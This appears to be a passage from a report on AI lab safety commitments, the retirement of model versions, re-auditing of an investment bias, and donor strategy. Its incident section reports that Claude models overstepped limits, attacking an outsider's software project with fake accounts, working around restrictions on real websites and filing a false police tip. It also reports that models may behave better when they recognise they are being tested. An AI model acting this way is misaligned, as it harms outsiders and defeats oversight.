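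Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. Tests could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold, which left the company with a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND, for example, considers the highest level of protection against theft by state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. But it conceded in the same document that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before it had been tested.

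Williams and Freund disliked the new version of Anthropic's rules at first but later came to view it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. The new risk reports also cover some models the company uses only internally. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

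By the middle of 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped similar promises, though Anthropic did not necessarily cause this. OpenAI had already announced in April 2025 that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protections. Anthropic had widened its own exception six months earlier, so OpenAI may have copied it, or it may have faced the same competition and thought of the exception independently.

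### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, nine months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, Amodei announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic also moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

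This was 11 days after the stock market listing, when a company might be especially keen to please investors. But the shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have thought that customers would value the caution, or that a six-week delay hardly mattered. Either way, the delay can't show what Anthropic would do if a pause lasted a year and its share price halved.

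OpenAI also held back a model that autumn, scrapping Astra 6.1 in September. The journalist Jasper Jackson wrote in Transformer that this looked like a good decision, but that OpenAI shouldn't have been the one to make it. His objection applies to Anthropic as well, because a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it likes, and outsiders have no rule to hold it to.

### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

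A safer lab can increase the total risk if it makes its competitors rush. Suppose AI companies together create a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe, with each company contributing in proportion to its share of the industry. A new lab takes over a third of the industry and is half as dangerous as the companies it displaces, so the total falls to 8.3 percent. If the extra competition makes the remaining companies a quarter more dangerous, the total returns to 10 percent. If they instead copy the lab's safeguards and become a quarter less dangerous, it falls to 6.7 percent.

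Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after ChatGPT had started the race to sell chatbots. The delay supports Anthropic's claim that it gave up some commercial advantage for safety, but it also shows how little one lab's restraint achieved when a rival was ready to launch.

Since then Anthropic has competed hard. Calvin criticizes its $500 billion in deals for computing power, its in-house chip design team, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the fact that Claude now leads 26 percent of AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his September call for a slowdown. His reply answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't address whether Anthropic sped up AI development.

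Amodei also listed decisions that cost Anthropic money, including strict biological filters, a delay to its Mythos model, and a refusal to sell to China-based companies. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions.

Nobody can know how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful, or faster. Astral Codex Ten describes the usual defence of safety-focused labs: if they slowed down, less careful companies close behind would take the lead. This defence weakens as the safety-focused labs pull ahead, because they can slow down more without losing the lead. By late 2026 critics were accusing Anthropic of setting the pace. On the day of its stock market listing, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*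 (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that recent advances had led the company to activate part of its scaling policy. The Future of Life Institute condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build its own successors.

Anthropic's entry has probably sped up competition, since even Amodei accepts that a leading lab has this effect. The safeguards that other labs copied may outweigh this effect, but nobody has measured how much they reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

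### When Anthropic's own models did harm

In 2026 Claude models did several things that auditors would normally document about an established AI company. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test with Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

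The testers had left internet access on and switched Claude's cyber safeguards off, so the system was less restricted than the one ordinary customers use. But when the institute replayed the scenario and told Claude that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, the model attacked just as often. When the researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. The wrongly configured test explains how the model reached the internet, but not why it attacked someone it could identify as an outsider.

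Anthropic found other cases itself. On October 9 it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. They called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

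In a letter to Congress, Anthropic first blamed a configuration mistake for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, and said they were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this explanation, and by October it was calling Mythos 5's conduct in the British test "a severe form of dishonesty".

The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This quick, specific fix limits the damage a model can do during a test even if its behaviour stays the same. Evidence that the behaviour has improved is weaker. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's tests, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested. The drop in attacks may mean that the models have become safer or that they have become better at recognising tests.

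Outsiders have also checked Anthropic's broader claims. In October METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned models, in which Anthropic argued that the danger of catastrophic harm was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it. But it found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

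Anthropic might have published more than an ordinary developer would have. But although it presented itself as the careful company, it still needed a government institute to find one of its worst failures and METR to point out the limits of its safety argument. An auditing group would have no good reason to spend less time on Claude than on ChatGPT.

### Bengio's appeal to employees

On October 8, the day before Anthropic's report, Bengio published an open appeal in Transformer to people working at frontier labs. He wrote that if they truly put safety first, it was time to leave. He argued that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the main goal of preparing the next model for release. He had recently addressed the UN Security Council, where Altman and Amodei gave speeches very similar to his, and he thought their companies' actions did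 not match their words.

Bengio conceded that employees have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public and can use them to improve things. He also acknowledged that chief executives face pressure from shareholders and rivals. But he rejected the claim that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, and the belief within each company that only it would use such AI morally.

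He wrote partly from experience, having played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved. He saw something similar in the account of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon described colleagues who accepted that the race would happen and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible, even when they thought the whole thing might get out of control.

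Bengio is also recruiting experienced researchers for LawZero, and he told his readers so. He benefits if they accept his argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

Amodei gives the other side in his November essay, though he did not write it as a reply. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold a model back. If so, a careful person who resigns gives up some control over all three. He also thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, so he expects the work to continue no matter who does it.

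Whether an individual employee should stay depends mainly on who would take over the job. Someone who can delay a dangerous release, and whose successor wouldn't, should probably stay. Someone whose replacement would do much the same work loses little influence by leaving, and could do more at LawZero or an auditing group. Amodei's theory also suggests that resignations can be powerful. If companies change when recruits explain why they chose a rival, they should also notice when employees explain why they quit. Coxon's resignation was prominent enough to come up in September when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans.

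In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely, but says that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice. By that standard, Amodei's proposals for legislation count in Anthropic's favour, while the leaked draft counts against it.

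### What three labs can show

OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened important promises as they grew, so good intentions at the start are not enough to protect a safety mission. This does not prove that the desire for profit weakened the mission, because Anthropic also found that its tests were ambiguous and that some of its requirements were impossible to meet, and a nonprofit would have had the same problems.

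Meta wasn't founded to make AI safer, yet it retreated from a similar promise. That suggests a cause common to the whole industry, such as competition or the lack of firm laws, rather than one specific to labs that start with ideals. Google DeepMind's retreat fits this explanation too, although its founders did worry about safety.

The three labs also provide less evidence than three independent cases would, because Anthropic's founders and SSI's co-founder Sutskever all came from OpenAI and shared many beliefs about how AI would develop. SSI has no customers, so in principle it should show how a lab behaves without them, but it has published too little for anyone to compare its conduct with its promises.

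Whether a lab has stayed safer can mean whether it is safer than its rivals or as safe as it promised to be. Anthropic does fairly well against its rivals, since it still led the AI Safety Index in July 2026, but worse against its own promises. A customer choosing between chatbots needs the comparison with rivals, but someone deciding whether to found another such lab should look at the promises, because the new lab's founders will also be asking people to trust theirs.

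The choice is easier for donors because Anthropic no longer needs their money. A $500,000 grant would add less than 0.001% to what it raised from its listing. Founders of a new lab could make their promises harder to abandon by writing them into contracts with customers or investors, who could sue if the lab broke them. Anthropic's scaling policy had no such protection, and the company published nine versions of it in less than three years.

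## How long AI systems and findings about them last

Anthropic replaces its models about as often as it rewrites its scaling policy. Its *Model deprecations* lists nine versions of Claude Opus since February 2024. By December 2026, Anthropic had retired three of them and set a retirement date for a fourth. An audit of Claude Opus 4 from the summer of 2025 now describes a model that Anthropic no longer sells. The audit could be worthless or nearly as useful as before, depending on what else has changed.

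A *model version* is one exact model, such as Claude Opus 4. A *model family* is the line of versions that a company sells under one name, such as Opus. The *method* is the technique behind the family, in this case the language model. The *use* is the job people give the system, such as screening job applicants.

A family of AI systems, the method behind it and its use can end at different times. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down its video generator, Sora 2, and named no replacement, which ended that family. Microsoft ended one use of facial recognition when it retired its software for guessing people's gender, but the method continued. Hiring is a use that outlasts methods. Employers were already screening candidates with software when researchers audited pymetrics in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and they can now use a language model for the same task.

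### How soon companies retire a version

Counted from the dates in the models' names, the average life of the six Claude models dated 2024 was about 18 months. Anthropic has retired five of the seven dated 2025 and scheduled a sixth for retirement, and the average for those six is about 13 months. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows a wider range of lifespans. The company scheduled the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to shut down in October 2026, after more than three years, and GPT-5 in December 2026, after 16 months.

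OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available through its developer interface, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*. An auditor who tests through that interface may therefore be studying a model that most of the public no longer uses.

Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes model retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping old models public. The company acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they wanted to keep studying. It has promised to preserve the weights, and it hopes to make past models available again at some point.

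Auditors can lose their tools as well. OpenAI scheduled its platform for running tests to close in November 2026. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's developer interface no longer accepts the setting that controls how random Claude's answers are, so an auditor who relied on it can't repeat the test exactly with that version.

### An audit repeated after a year

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how these changes affect an audit. Language models acted as investors. Each read a startup pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's university and name varied, with pronouns changed to match the name.

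Each of the 36 names suggested a man or a woman from one of six groups, such as French, Han Chinese or Roma. The elite universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and each had a less prestigious counterpart in the same country. Combining every name with every university made 216 founders. Each model judged every founder 25 times, so one run took 5,400 calls per model.

Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same route. Facchini tested it again, along with the successors to all four models and a Claude model. In October 2026 Facchini ran six models on six different pitches, which brought the total to 248,400 calls over 13 months.

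In the table, the elite premium is how much more money founders from elite universities received on average, counting a refusal to invest as zero.

| Model tested in September 2025 | What happened to it | Elite premium, 2025 | Successor's elite premium, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Still available, but behaved differently | €16,950 | €24,987 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Retired in June 2026 | €32,141 | €21,051 |
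| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Withdrawn from the access route in May 2026 | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral Large | Retired in May 2026 | €24,084 | €19,691 |

GPT-4.1 received the same prompts in both years. Its elite premium fell to €12,966, its preference for French names disappeared, and its penalties for attending a Chinese or British university rather than an American one shrank by more than half. Across the nine effects Facchini measured, a change this large would occur by chance about once in 200 tries. No single effect passed the strictest test, which treats the 36 names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the sample. Five weeks later the premium was almost the same, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain the change over the year.

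Nobody outside OpenAI can tell what caused it. The company may have changed how it runs the model or put a different model under the same name. Facchini's software didn't record which model answered in 2025, so readers must rely on the code that sent the requests to identify that year's GPT-4.1.

In all 16 runs on the original pitch, the models favoured founders from elite universities. The preference ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the amounts varied). Across the six pitches, the preference was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions came from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

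The preference could also change form from one model to the next. DeepSeek's old model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor did so 33 points more often. But among the founders who got money, the gap in the amount fell from about €30,000 to about €9,000, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

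Facchini concludes that a whole class of models can share a bias, but that evidence of it applies only to the model tested, on the date of the test. The proposed reason for the shared bias is that companies train on similar data, which reflects what investors did in the past. A regulator with the 2025 results could have correctly predicted the same preference in 2026, but would have been wrong to rely on any of the numbers. Local Law 144, New York's rule on hiring software, accepts an audit for up to a year, yet three of the four models were gone within nine months.

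Customers may get little warning when a model changes or is retired. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, with exceptions for safety and legal compliance, but it gave users of GPT-4.1 only three months and didn't explain why. Mistral also promised six months and gave three. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a customer could keep using the old name and get a different model. None of the contracts Facchini examined guaranteed that a model would stay the same.

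Facchini recommends testing successive models in a class, repeating an audit whenever the provider changes the model, and requiring every answer to be labelled with the model version that produced it. Auditing groups should be able to afford the repeat tests because the questions and scoring method already exist.

### How far the result extends

The study covers one task. An elite degree is also not a protected characteristic like ethnicity or sex, and investors might have good reasons to value one. Facchini developed the theory after seeing the results of the first two rounds, so those results support it less strongly than they would have if the theory had come first.

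The choice of bias is a bigger problem. Facchini wanted an effect that was large and present in all the models, because a small one would be hard to tell from noise. But a shared effect is also the kind most likely to reappear in the next model. GPT-4.1's preference for French names disappeared within the year, so the study does contain one finding that may have expired completely, though with only six names for each group, that result is uncertain too.

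An auditor can get some idea of which findings will last by testing several companies' models at once. If they all have the same fault, the cause is more likely something they share, such as their training data, and the next version will probably have it too. A fault in only one model may disappear when that model is replaced. This is a guess from one study, but acting on it takes little effort. Gender Shades fits it, because the re-audit found the same weakness on darker-skinned women in two more companies' products.

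### How soon alternatives go out of date

A nonprofit's model can be out of date as a product on the day it comes out. Olmo 3 and Comma, for example, were behind existing models at release. Models built for research stay useful longer. Pythia can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, compared with about 64,000 for Olmicro, but more than three years later Ai2 copied its approach of training models of several sizes in the same way.

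Open weights also help findings last. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines decides when to change it, so an audit of that model can stay accurate for as long as the hospital keeps the same version and settings. Facchini excludes such models from the theory for this reason. Keeping an old version can still become dangerous, because the hospital may miss the developer's improvements in later versions.

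An alternative that depends on an incumbent's model has much less protection. OpenAI let customers *fine-tune* its models, which means training them further for a particular purpose. It scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to shut down with the originals in October 2026, and from January 2027 its existing customers will not be able to start any new fine-tuning. A charity that had built a safer advice service this way would have to rebuild it on another model and test it again.

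Nobody seems to have tracked safety methods through several generations of models the way Facchini tracked a bias. One method that has lasted is rewarding a model for answers that people prefer, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT in 2022 and developers still use. It has lasted partly because it makes chatbots more pleasant to use, and Bengio blames it for teaching them to flatter. Its continued use shows that companies find it useful, but not that it makes models safe.

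The best guide to how long a newer method will last is what it needs from the model. A filter that reads questions and answers can work with a new version of the model, although someone has to check that it still catches the same things. Companies can also change a filter without changing the model. Facchini records that Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 with a new safety filter and the same weights. The lie detectors that read a model's internal activity are more fragile, because a new model may represent the same information differently. Researchers could reuse the training procedure, but they would need new examples and tests.

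Mathematical definitions of safety depend least on any particular model. RESI's work could outlast language models if its definitions apply to whatever replaces them. But a definition can last for decades without preventing any harm if it never becomes part of a working system.

### The dispute over language models

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the next breakthrough will come from a different method. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports a speech he gave in Seoul in October. He accepted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where the sequences they predict are fairly regular, but said the physical world is much less predictable. A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

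LeCun wants to build *world models*, which would learn how physical things behave and predict what an action will do. He left Meta to work on them at his startup, AMI, and calls language models a dead end, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes another computer scientist, Louis Castricato, who began to feel the same way in his eighth year of studying language models.

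Others expect language models to change gradually rather than be replaced. One of Demski's critics thought they would probably need only some additions to reach artificial general intelligence. The record so far fits gradual change fairly well, since developers have released many versions of both Claude and GPT without abandoning the underlying method. But it can't settle the dispute, because people would also see steady upgrades in the years before a replacement arrived.

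Gradual change in how AI systems are built can still be large. Language models traditionally rely on *attention*, in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. In Olmicro, Ai2 uses attention in only a fifth of the layers. The rest are recurrent, meaning they carry forward a running summary of the text, which takes less memory. Auditors who ask Olmicro questions can work as before, but a tool that looks for faults in the attention layers would miss four fifths of the layers.

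The two sides may also be talking about different uses of AI. A method can be a dead end for building robots and still be the best way to answer questions about voting. World models could become the standard technology for driving while companies continue to screen job applicants with language models, and an auditor's work on hiring would be just as useful. LeCun's argument matters more to someone deciding whether to spend ten years making language models safe enough to control machines in the physical world.

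Both sides have money at stake. LeCun was raising $1 billion for his own approach when he criticised the leading labs in June (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). The labs have sold investors on language models.

### Falling share prices and continuing use

LeCun also warned in June of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI labs raised their prices. By mid-November, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, thought the bubble had begun to burst. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he argues that AI companies can't keep a lead because they use similar techniques and train on similar data, so they end up in price wars. He admits that the high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. Three days later, in *Game over, man* (2026), he wrote that the bubble seemed to have popped.

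Facchini uses the same similarity between models to explain why they share a bias. If both are right, this similarity makes AI companies a poor investment but also makes findings about their models last longer.

In the week of Anthropic's stock market listing, the Nasdaq fell 10 percent, its worst week since 2020, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value. But Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, points out that Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue more than double that of a year earlier. High interest rates contributed to the fall, as did the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, after a scandal. US stock futures rebounded sharply the next Monday, when Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. The economist Dean Baker still expected the decline to continue, and in *The AI Bubble* (2026) he argued that the bubble would do less damage if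 it ended early.

ChatGPT use did not collapse as share prices did. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of November, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). On December 3, after share prices had fallen, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reported more than 1.2 billion, over 100 million of them paying. OpenAI supplied both figures, and they are too rounded to show a small decline.

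The figures for businesses all come from before the crash. The US Census Bureau's survey found that 17.3 percent of businesses used AI in November 2025 and 24.6 percent by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) found that use was rising among businesses of every size and had reached 40.7 percent of those with 250 or more employees. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September. This much higher figure comes from customers of Ramp, which sells software for managing spending, and they may be keener than most on new technology.

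Chipmakers' shares had already fallen in October despite record profits and booming demand for AI, according to CNA's *Why are AI stocks tumbling when demand is still booming?* (2026). Croucher compares the crash with the end of the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Many of the companies that had built the networks went bankrupt, but people still used the networks as demand eventually caught up. If AI follows that pattern, some model families will end with their makers, while the method and its uses continue.

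A shortage of money could lengthen or shorten the life of individual model versions. Anthropic retires old models to make room for new ones, so if a shortage led it to release new models less often, it might keep the old ones longer, and audits of them would stay current for longer. A company that ran out of money might instead switch off all its models at once. People who had downloaded its open-weight models could go on running them, but the company would no longer be there to fix their faults.

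## How uncertainty about a technology's lifespan should change the split

Nobody knows whether companies will still be building chatbots on language models in ten years, but funders have to divide their budgets now. A simple model can show which of their guesses about the future matter most. The one below is this report's own, and its numbers are illustrative.

### A simple model

Suppose a donor can spend the same amount either on exposing an existing technology's harms or on building an alternative. Let *d* be the number of years before the effort starts to reduce harm, and *r* the share of the yearly harm it removes from then on. The technology is replaced at a constant yearly rate λ, so its chance of still being in use after *t* years is *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup> and its expected life is 1/λ years. When λ is 0.1, the technology has about a 10 percent chance of being replaced each year and lasts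 ten years on average.

An effort achieves nothing unless the technology survives for *d* years, which has a probability of *e*<sup>−λ*d*</sup>. A technology that does survive will last another 1/λ years on average, because a constant rate takes no account of age. The effort removes a share *r* of the harm in each of those years. Its expected value, counted in years of the technology's full harm, is therefore:

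*r* × *e*<sup>−λ*d*</sup> / λ

Microsoft and Megvii released new versions of their systems just over six months after they received the Gender Shades results, so this example assumes that exposure takes half a year to work. It also assumes that exposure removes 10 percent of the harm, and that building a safer alternative takes three and a half years and removes 30 percent. The 30 percent could be an expected value, such as a one-in-three chance of removing 90 percent.

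Both values contain the same 1/λ, which cancels when the donor compares them. Building is better when ln(*r*<sub>b</sub> / *r*<sub>e</sub>) is greater than λ(*d*<sub>b</sub> − *d*<sub>e</sub>), where b stands for building and e for exposure. Here the ratio is 3, whose natural logarithm is about 1.10, and building takes three years longer, so the two break even when λ is about 0.37, which is an expected life of about 2.7 years. The donor should choose exposure for a technology with a shorter expected life and building for one with a longer one.

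The right λ depends on where the harm comes from. The Claude models dated 2025 lasted about 13 months on average, a λ of about 0.9, so a three-year project to replace one version would make little sense. If the harm comes from the method, or from how employers use it, λ is the rate at which people abandon that method or use.

### Why long-lived technologies dominate

Donors seldom know λ. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1 or 0.1, which means an average lifespan of either one year or ten.

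| Yearly rate of replacement | Expected life | Value of exposure | Value of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 0.95 | 2.11 |
| Equally likely to be 1 or 0.1 | 5.5 years | 0.51 | 1.06 |
| Certain to be 0.55 | 1.8 years | 0.14 | 0.08 |

If the two rates are equally likely, building is worth about twice as much as exposure. But a donor who first averaged the rates would get 0.55, well above the break-even rate of 0.37, and would choose exposure.

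That donor averaged too early. If the technology is short-lived, neither effort has much harm left to prevent, so choosing building by mistake loses only about 0.05, whereas choosing exposure by mistake loses 1.16 if the technology is long-lived. The average rate doesn't reflect this difference because the long-lived case, where the choice matters more, has the lower rate. Averaging the two lifespans instead gives 5.5 years, which would lead to the right choice here but still understate the value of building.

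Even so, building will probably fail, because the technology has a 37 percent chance of still being in use after three and a half years (3 percent in the short-lived case and 70 percent in the long-lived one). A foundation with dozens of projects can accept those odds more easily than a donor who can afford only one.

If a technology does survive that long, the odds are 70 to 3, or about 96 percent, that it is the long-lived kind (λ = 0.1), and its expected remaining life has risen from 5.5 years at the start to 9.6. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) explains this pattern, in which things that have lasted longer tend to have longer futures. It shows that the pattern can arise even when the rate of failure is constant or rising, as long as nobody knows how high the rate is, although people often assume that things must become sturdier with age.

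The case for building can depend too heavily on a small chance that the technology will last a long time. Suppose a technology has a 99 percent chance of being the one-year kind and a 1 percent chance of lasting a century on average. Building is still worth nearly twice as much as exposure, 0.30 against 0.16, although exposure would be better 99 times out of 100. Tarsney finds the same problem in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, using a similar model of whether people can improve the very distant future. He assumes a constant yearly rate at which later events undo what people have achieved. Under cautious assumptions, $1 million spent on preventing human extinction does more good than an excellent short-term use of the money only if that rate is below about 1 in 7,400. Allowing for uncertainty about the rate strengthens the case for long-term work, but it also makes the case depend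 on small chances of enormous results, which critics call fanaticism.

A donor can limit this problem by counting only the benefits within a fixed period. With even odds between the two original rates, building is still ahead over ten years, by 0.51 to 0.32, but exposure is ahead over five, by 0.20 to 0.15. The two are equal at just under six years. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within five years and make today's products irrelevant should therefore favour exposure.

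Few people should be very sure when AI will become a transformative technology. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, notes that forecasts often span several decades, and that even people who expect it soon leave a significant chance of a much later date. He recommends hedging now against an early arrival while also preparing for a late one.

### What survives a replacement

In the model so far, an effort stops producing value when the technology it addresses is replaced, but some of the value may carry over. For example, a new technology might replace the old one two years into a ten-year period.

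Exposure starts to work after six months and removes 10 percent of the harm for a year and a half, which prevents 0.15 years' worth of harm. If a fifth of its effect carries over, it removes 2 percent for the remaining eight years, which adds 0.16, for a total of 0.31.

The safer alternative isn't ready until a year and a half after the old technology has gone, so building it is worth nothing if none of its effect carries over to the new technology. If half its effect carries over, it removes 15 percent of the new technology's harm for six and a half years. That makes building worth 0.975, about three times exposure's 0.31. A carry-over of only about 16 percent would be enough for building to match exposure.

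That comparison assumes that the auditors do their work only once. If they repeat the audit when the new technology arrives, and the second audit works as well as the first, exposure is worth 0.91, almost as much as building. But the donor has to pay for the second audit. When technologies change often, a single audit loses much of its value, so a donor who chooses exposure should set money aside for re-audits.

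Facchini followed a bias into successor models, which suggests that knowledge of a fault in one model can apply to the next. But a repair may not carry over, because the company may train the next version on the same kind of data and bring the fault back. Auditors can then use the old audit to decide where to look, but it won't reduce harm until someone makes the company fix the fault again.

Builders need to be equally specific about which parts of a project would survive a change of method. If the donor can't identify those parts, a carry-over of 0.5 is too high.

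### When the effort changes the lifespan

The model also assumes, often wrongly, that the donor's choice doesn't affect how long the technology lasts. An audit can lead a company to retire a product or to make repairs that keep it in use.

Suppose an existing AI product would last four years before something harmless replaced it. If an audit led to repairs that cut the product's harm by 10 percent from the start, it would prevent 0.4 years' worth of harm. If the audit also helped critics end the product a year early, it would prevent 1.3 years' worth. But if the repairs made customers comfortable enough to keep the product for six years, the total harm would rise from 4 years' worth to 5.4.

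The answer changes if the successor would have been just as harmful. Keeping a repaired technology in use for longer then does some good, because the successor might lack the repair. Auditors who hope to shorten a technology's life should therefore have some idea of what people will use instead, which is another reason to care whether anyone is building an alternative.

### Lock-in

Early users can also decide which technology lasts. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur shows that when each technology improves as more people adopt it, chance events can settle the market on one that isn't the most efficient. Ordinary taxes and subsidies may then fail to shift the market. Expectations can strengthen this lock-in, since buyers have a reason to choose the technology they expect everyone else to choose.

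Suppose an incumbent technology is worth 10 points to each user and a safer alternative 12, and that each gains a point for every million people who use it. If both start with no users, newcomers prefer the safer one. If the incumbent already has three million users, newcomers choose it because it is worth 13 points to the alternative's 12. Each further million users makes it harder for the alternative to catch up, even though everyone would be better off if they all switched together.

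The technology doesn't need to improve for this to happen. *Path Dependence* gives the example of a track gauge, which becomes more valuable to a railway as more connecting lines use it.

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) applies Arthur's theory to the light water reactor, which uses ordinary water and dominates the market for nuclear power stations. Cowan considers it inferior to other designs. The US Navy chose it for submarines, and by the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more. Light water therefore had a large head start when electricity companies began to want reactors.

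The manufacturers increased this lead. Westinghouse and General Electric offered power stations at a fixed price and covered any unexpected costs themselves. In 1963 General Electric announced a plant that it said would produce electricity at 60 percent below the cost the US Atomic Energy Commission had quoted the year before. Builders also learned from each plant they completed. Cowan cites one estimate that building the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and building the second cut it by another 4 percent.

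Buyers relied heavily on expectations. In 1968 the largest light water reactor that had run for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was meant to produce 926. US subsidies for reactors in Europe covered only types that Americans had tested, and France gave up its own gas-cooled design.

The early buyers weren't obviously foolish, though. In cost studies from the early 1950s, a light water design was the cheapest of those compared, at 6.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour, and the most expensive was 10.3 mills. The engineer who summarised the studies warned that even this gap might be within the margin of error. Cowan judges the designs using decades of operating experience that nobody had when the choice was still easy to change.

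Lock-in can reverse the result of the simple model. Suppose λ is 0.1, which normally favours building, but most users settle on the incumbent after three years. An alternative that arrives six months after that might remove only 3 percent of the harm instead of 30. Building it would then be worth 0.21, far less than exposure's 0.95. If a rougher version could be ready after two and a half years and remove 15 percent of the harm, it would be worth 1.17, so the builder should release that version instead.

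But releasing early can lock in the wrong alternative. The navy needed a reactor that suited submarines, and electricity companies ended up with much the same technology. An AI system that is safer on the few measures people can test today could similarly become the standard before anyone discovers its other faults.

Lock-in to a particular AI company seems fairly weak at the moment, at least among software developers, who can switch suppliers easily through services such as OpenRouter. Lock-in to language models as a method could be stronger, because competing companies all use and improve it. A developer who moves from ChatGPT to DeepSeek is still using a language model, so the ease of switching suppliers is little evidence that customers would switch to a replacement for language models.

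### Harms that appear too late

The light water reactor is an example of a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980. People can change a technology most easily when it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify changing it. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

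*Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the usual reason, which is that many effects become visible only once people use a technology on a large scale. Nobody could have counted wrong answers about voting deadlines before voters started asking chatbots about them.

Early audits help with this dilemma by revealing harms sooner, and alternatives help by making it easier to act once the harms are known. But an audit may change very little if it is published after lock-in, and developers who build an alternative before anyone understands the harm may fix the wrong problem.

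Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. When they can't tell what a correction will cost, he recommended options with low fixed costs, so that they lose less if they choose wrong. He also wanted society to keep several technical options available. In case studies that included nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks and the US space shuttle, he identified features that make mistakes expensive: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

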